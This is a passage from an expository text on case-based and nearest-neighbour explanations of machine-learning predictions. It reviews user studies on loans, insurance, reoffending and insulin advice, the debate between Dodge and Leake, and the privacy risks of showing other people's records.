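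Ten more correct answers in 154 is a substantial gain, and where nobody will dispute individual neighbours, the learned embedding is the better choice. Where somebody will, an analyst should first find out how much of the gain a simpler learned distance can provide. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that it may be a large part. When they replaced ModernNCA's deep layers with a single linear one, its average rank among four versions worsened from 2.33 to 2.78 on classification tasks, but only from 2.33 to 2.43 on regression tasks. (Even the linear version passed the numerical features through a non-linear step first, so its distance was not fully readable either.)

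## Loans, insurance and reoffending: how people respond to explanations by similar cases

People are most likely to dispute a neighbour when the decision is about themselves. An applicant refused a loan may well ask why a stranger's record should count against them. In experiments on decisions like this, people have mostly responded less favourably to explanations by past cases than participants in the blood-alcohol studies did.

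### Sarah and Claire

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote short stories in which a computer decides against somebody. In one of them, an insurer's program refuses Sarah its cheapest premium. She is 35, has driven for 17 years, and drives 800 miles a month, a fifth of them at night. The insurer could explain the refusal in four ways:

- **Input influence** lists the features and how strongly each counted for or against her.
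- **Sensitivity** tells her how much each feature would have to change for the decision to change, which amounts to a set of simple counterfactuals.
- **Demographic** gives statistics on the outcomes of people of the same age, gender or income.
- **Case-based** describes one similar customer. Sarah's is Claire, who was 38, had driven for 18 years, drove 850 miles a month, a quarter of them at night, and had an accident the following year.

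Claire is not a very good precedent for Sarah, because Claire drove more and did more of her driving at night. Sarah can make the same objection as the drinker in the Dublin pub whose nearest neighbour had drunk more than he had.

Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood the process, whether it used appropriate factors, whether it was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome. In one online experiment, 325 people were split into five groups, and each person judged 12 decisions that all came with the same kind of explanation or with none. The kind of explanation made little difference to the ratings. In the other, 65 people each saw one applicant refused by four different lenders or insurers, each giving a different kind of explanation. Here the case-based explanation scored lower than the sensitivity one on appropriate factors and fair process, and for loans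 also on whether the applicant deserved the outcome. It sometimes scored lower than the other two explanations too.

Interviews with 19 people suggest why. Some objected to judging one person by another, and one pointed out that an employee might do well in a new post even if a similar colleague had not. Another wanted to know how many past customers the decision was based on. The sensitivity explanation showed applicants something they could do, such as ask for a smaller loan, but Sarah can't tell from Claire's record what to change.

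The larger experiment is closer to ordinary use, because most people get a single explanation for a decision, and it gives little sign that people dislike explanations by similar cases. Every decision in these stories was unfavourable, and Binns and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves instead of taking them from a working model.

### When the past cases contradict the prediction

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested the same four kinds of explanation with a real model, which predicted whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. The model used logistic regression, which adds up a contribution from each feature and converts the total into a probability. Its features were race, age group, number of previous convictions, juvenile convictions and the seriousness of the charge. It was right about 67 per cent of the time.

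The case-based explanation gave the percentage of identical past defendants whose outcome matched the prediction. Identical defendants were easy to find because these features allow only 200 profiles and the file held 4,222 past cases, about 21 per profile on average. If there was no exact match, the program showed the nearest case.

Each of the 160 participants judged six predictions with one kind of explanation. Those who saw similar cases gave the lowest fairness ratings, but the differences were of borderline significance (p = 0.06 against input influence and 0.08 against demographics), and only after Dodge and colleagues adjusted for people's existing views on machine learning and the use of race. In their comments, participants complained that cases revealed little about how the program reached its answer. One thought it unfair to compare a defendant with only 22 identical people, of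 whom barely more than half had reoffended. Another asked whether anyone is really identical once more factors are considered.

The complaint about weak support was often justified. For 16 per cent of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical past defendants had the predicted outcome, so the explanation contradicted the prediction. For 24 per cent, the share was between 45 and 55 per cent, which hardly supports either answer. (The two groups overlap.)

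An invented file with two features shows how such a contradiction can arise:

| Past defendants | Number | Reoffended | Share | Probability from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, no previous convictions | 200 | 88 | 44% | 40% |
| Under 30, previous convictions | 50 | 22 | 44% | 60% |
| 30 or over, no previous convictions | 200 | 12 | 6% | 10% |
| 30 or over, previous convictions | 200 | 48 | 24% | 20% |

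In its ordinary form, logistic regression assumes that previous convictions multiply the odds of reoffending by the same factor at every age. In this file they multiply the odds by about five for older defendants and make no difference for younger ones. The best-fitting single factor is 2.25, which raises the predicted chance of reoffending to 60 per cent for the small group of younger defendants with convictions. The program therefore predicts that such a person will reoffend, and explains this by reporting that 22 of 50 identical people did. A k-NN program with those 50 people as its neighbours would have predicted that the person would not reoffend.

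The formula may still be right when this happens, because it draws on all 650 cases and a small group can mislead by chance. If 60 per cent of a population reoffend, in about one in six random groups of 21, fewer than half will have reoffended. But the contradiction makes it obvious that the identical defendants did not determine the prediction.

The weak percentages also helped participants recognise unfair predictions. Dodge and colleagues included some predictions that changed when they altered only the defendant's race. People rated these as less fair than the others, and the gap was wider with case-based and sensitivity explanations than with the two kinds that describe the model as a whole. Such predictions lie close to the decision boundary, where the identical past cases tend to split nearly evenly between the two outcomes. A low fairness rating can therefore mean that the explanation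 helped someone notice a real problem.

### Advice about insulin

Fairness ratings don't show whether an explanation helps anyone decide. To measure that in *Evaluating XAI* (2021), van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues asked healthy volunteers to imagine they had diabetes. A fictitious program advised them to take more or less insulin than usual, depending on things like the temperature, planned exercise and hours of sleep.

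One group saw two past situations with each piece of advice. For example, if the program advised a lower dose at 8 degrees, the explanation might be that the same advice was correct yesterday at 7 degrees, while a normal dose was correct two months ago at 31 degrees. A second group saw a rule with the temperature thresholds, and a third saw only the advice. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand.

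In the first experiment, with 45 people, the rules helped participants identify which factor had decided the advice, but the examples did no better than no explanation. Neither helped participants predict what the program would advise in new situations. How well participants thought they understood the program had almost no correlation with how well they predicted its advice.

In the second experiment, with 45 other people, the advice was right only two thirds of the time. Participants could learn this from feedback on 18 practice decisions before they made 30 more. Those who saw examples followed the advice significantly more often than those who saw no explanation, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. Following right advice adds a correct decision and following wrong advice takes one away, so a good part of the extra agreement was probably with wrong advice. (With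 15 people per group, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement.)

Other kinds of explanation can have the same effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when they also saw a neutrally worded explanation than when they saw the prediction alone.

### Neighbours that show the program's mistakes

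Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found a much better result for explanations by similar cases. Half of their 26 participants judged from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half judged from an online biography which of five occupations a person had.

Everyone first decided 16 cases alone, and then the same 16 in a different order with a program's predictions. For eight of these they also saw feature scores from LIME, the method that fits a simple formula around the query. For the other eight they saw the two nearest past cases, each with its actual outcome and with what the program had predicted for it. The program was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and Chen and colleagues chose the cases so that it was right on 62.5 per cent of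 them. The published counts give these shares of correct decisions:

| Help | Income, all cases | Program right | Program wrong | Occupation, all cases | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 73% | 41% | 60% | 68% | 47% |
| Prediction and feature scores | 61% | 86% | 18% | 64% | 89% | 23% |
| Prediction and two neighbours | 71% | 91% | 38% | 71% | 85% | 49% |

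People shown feature scores followed the program whether it was right or wrong. People shown neighbours gained nearly as much from its right answers and lost almost nothing from its wrong ones, so they did better than people without help and better than the program alone. The improvement over no help was significant for occupations (p = 0.04) and borderline for income (p = 0.07), but Chen and colleagues advise caution about these values because the study was small.

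The past outcomes alone can't explain the gain, because copying the nearest neighbour's outcome would have been right only 60 to 63 per cent of the time. Seeing the program's own mistakes seems to have helped most. In 23 of the 78 decisions where the program was wrong, it had also been wrong about both neighbours. This never happened in the 130 decisions where it was right. Participants gave the correct answer in 20 of those 23 decisions, but in only 14 of the other 55. When they thought aloud, most were quick to discount a program that had just misjudged two similar people. The insulin examples only showed advice that had turned out to be correct, so they could not serve as this kind of warning.

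The warning depends on the program mispredicting some of its own past cases, so a model that reproduces every stored outcome would never give it. A k-NN program could give the warning by predicting each neighbour's outcome from the other stored cases, as in cross-validation.

There are several reasons not to expect the same gain elsewhere. No group saw the predictions without an explanation, so the comparison with people who had no help cannot separate the effect of the neighbours from that of the predictions. The participants were highly educated, 42 per cent called themselves experts in machine learning, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful. The program was also wrong more often in the study than on ordinary test data, where it was right 80.8 per cent of the time for income and 75.4 per cent for occupations. If people with neighbours kept the rates in the last row of the table,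 they would be right 80.7 and 75.8 per cent of the time on ordinary data, about as often as if they had accepted every prediction.

### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested whether language models could take the participants' place. They gave 14 models adapted versions of five earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues. (Kenny had earlier developed the twin systems for image classifiers with Keane.)

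Kenny and colleagues rebuilt the task from similar census data because the original income cases were not available. Each model judged 26 sets of 16 people under the same three conditions: no help, a prediction with feature scores, and a prediction with two neighbours. They then compared the order of the three conditions for the models with the order for people, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

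All 14 models had a positive correlation with the human order on the income task. Four matched it exactly, one had a tie, and nine scored 0.5, meaning two adjacent conditions had swapped places. A random order of three conditions scores 0.5 or more half the time, so these results are less impressive than they seem. When Kenny and colleagues resampled the answers, the correlation stayed clearly positive for only eight models.

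The human order is also partly arbitrary, because people got 61.1 per cent right with no help and 60.6 per cent with feature scores. A model that reverses these two barely differs from people, yet it can get the same score, 0.5, as a model that contradicts the main finding by doing better with no help than with neighbours.

The models did so well on the occupation task without explanations that they had little room to improve, and Kenny and colleagues left the task out of their main analysis. Across all five studies, the average correlation was 0.65. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to complement tests with people, for example to decide which explanations are worth testing, which seems reasonable. But they did not repeat the experiment with new participants, so the finding that neighbours helped people judge incomes and occupations still rests on 26 participants.

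### Dodge's objections and Leake's replies

Jonathan Dodge, who led the reoffending study, later conjectured in *Position* (Dodge, 2022) that explaining predictions by similar cases is a bad idea unless the model is k-NN or something like it. He accepts that for k-NN such an explanation is at least *sound*, meaning that it contains nothing false about the model, but adds that his other criticisms may still apply. Leake (2022) replied to him in *Case-Based Explanation*.

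Dodge's complaint that users seem to dislike cases rests on the insurance, reoffending and insulin studies. Leake replies that other experiments, including the blood-alcohol one, have favoured cases, and that Binns and colleagues found the dislike mainly when people could compare explanations. He also thinks insurance was a poor test, because reasoning from cases assumes that similar problems have similar solutions, and accidents depend so much on luck that people were right to find Claire unconvincing. He considers explaining by cases appropriate only where predicting from cases would be, and expects cases to work better for something like valuing property.

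This condition is sensible, but it doesn't rule out insurance altogether. Similar drivers can have similar risks even if only a few of them have accidents. If 5 per cent of drivers like Sarah have an accident each year, a list of 200 of them will contain about ten accidents, and an insurer could reasonably set a price on that basis. The mistake was to show only one driver. An analyst can check the condition in advance by measuring how well k-NN predicts the past cases from one another. The dislike can affect a true nearest-neighbour model as much as any other, because people react to what they see on the screen.

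Dodge also objects that explanations by cases depend on distance, which is only loosely related to what matters. A small difference can change the decision near the boundary but have no effect elsewhere. Data about people are always incomplete. Sarah's insurer doesn't record how much she drinks or how much she enjoys taking risks, and adding either feature might give her different neighbours. Leake accepts that this is a challenge, but points out that researchers have found good features in many fields and that a program can explain its measure of similarity too. The objection is more serious for k-NN than for other models, because a bad distance spoils the prediction as well as the explanation. But the badly chosen neighbours are the reason for the prediction, so someone who sees them has a chance of spotting the fault.

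Dodge calls similar cases weak evidence for a strong claim, because examples cannot prove a general statement and sometimes contradict the prediction. In his view they describe a decision without justifying it. Leake agrees that they prove nothing, but thinks they can still be useful. If the records are reliable and similar cases tend to turn out alike, a past case offers some assurance that the answer is right. A reader who knows the field can compare the case with the query and judge for themselves. If the program selects cases by the factors that the model used, as twin systems try to do, the cases also show something about how the model works.

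A k-NN model meets that last requirement automatically, and it mostly avoids the contradictions because, in a plain vote between two classes, at least half of the neighbours always agree with the prediction. Contradictions can reappear if the program weights the neighbours by distance. For instance, two of the three flats nearest to the estate agent's query had sold within a month, yet the weighted answer was "no", so the agent would have to show the weights as well. Dodge's point about weak evidence still applies to k-NN when the vote is close.

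The remaining objection Leake considers is that the past cases must be available and someone must be allowed to show them. He concedes that there has been little research on privacy, and answers that other explanations have drawbacks too, such as revealing a company's trade knowledge. This is his least convincing reply, particularly for k-NN, because a k-NN program has to search the past records for every new applicant, while a bank that uses logistic regression no longer needs them once it has fitted its formula.

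### Showing other people's records

The details in a record can identify someone even when their name is left out, which Dodge calls indirect identification. If Claire were a real customer, a colleague who knew her age, when she passed her driving test and how far she commuted might recognise her in Sarah's explanation and learn that she speeds and has had an accident.

Somebody who can submit queries can search for Claire by entering what they know about her as if she were a new applicant. If she is in the file, she will probably be the nearest neighbour, and the program will display the rest of her record. Finding out whether a person is in the data is called *membership inference*, and that alone could be harmful if the file lists patients at a particular clinic. With k = 1, hiding the neighbours would not fully protect her, because the prediction for her exact details is her own recorded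 outcome.

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) was the first extensive study of how explanations leak training data. *SoK* (2023), a survey, describes explanations by examples as highly vulnerable, because someone who enters a case that is already in the file is likely to get the same case back as the explanation. An attacker can also use each revealed case to find others, and can recover most of the file this way when cases have many features. Medical images add a further risk because the picture itself may identify the patient. *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement* (2023) cites research in which deep learning re-identified patients from their chest X-rays.

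Companies can't always avoid the problem by refusing to explain. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer has a right to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. If a company believes that the explanation would contain other people's personal data, as a list of neighbours clearly would, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

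One remedy is to make the records less exact. Claire's could give her age as 35 to 40 and her mileage as 800 to 900 a month. Under *k-anonymity*, a program shows a profile only if it fits at least k people (this k is different from the one in k-NN). This still fails if they all share the sensitive fact. If everyone who fits Claire's profile had an accident, her colleague can tell that she had one without knowing which record is hers. Anonymising can also damage the explanation. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) applied k-anonymity to counterfactuals for credit decisions and found that far fewer remained valid, even with groups of two. The damage is smaller for real neighbours, because their outcomes stay true and a reader can still count the votes, but the reader can no longer check the distances.

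Another option with images is to alter the case. *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) requires the altered image to remain intelligible, protect the patient's privacy, and keep the medical evidence that made it a useful explanation. *Disentanglement* is meant to meet these requirements by training a network to separate the features that identify a person from those that show the disease, so that a program can replace only the identifying features. The doctor then sees an image that the classifier never compared with the query. Running the altered image through the classifier would at least show whether it still counts as a close neighbour.

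A program can also invent a case from scratch. *Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning* (2024) proposes this for hospitals that train a model together without sharing records, since the most similar patient may be at a hospital that cannot release the image. Of these approaches, this is the least faithful. An invented patient has no observed outcome, so the case is no evidence that similar patients had the predicted disease. Correcting a wrong label on the invented case also doesn't change the prediction.

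Invented cases are not automatically private either. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) adapted existing attacks on synthetic data and inferred who was in the training data from a set of counterfactuals alone, without access to the model.

If the cases are altered, a k-NN explanation can still be exact as long as the predictions are also made from the altered file, because the cases shown are then the ones that voted. The predictions will probably be less accurate, but the analyst can measure the loss by testing them on real cases. Alternatively, a bank could give the applicant only the vote and approximate profiles, and let an auditor who is allowed to see the full records check the distances.
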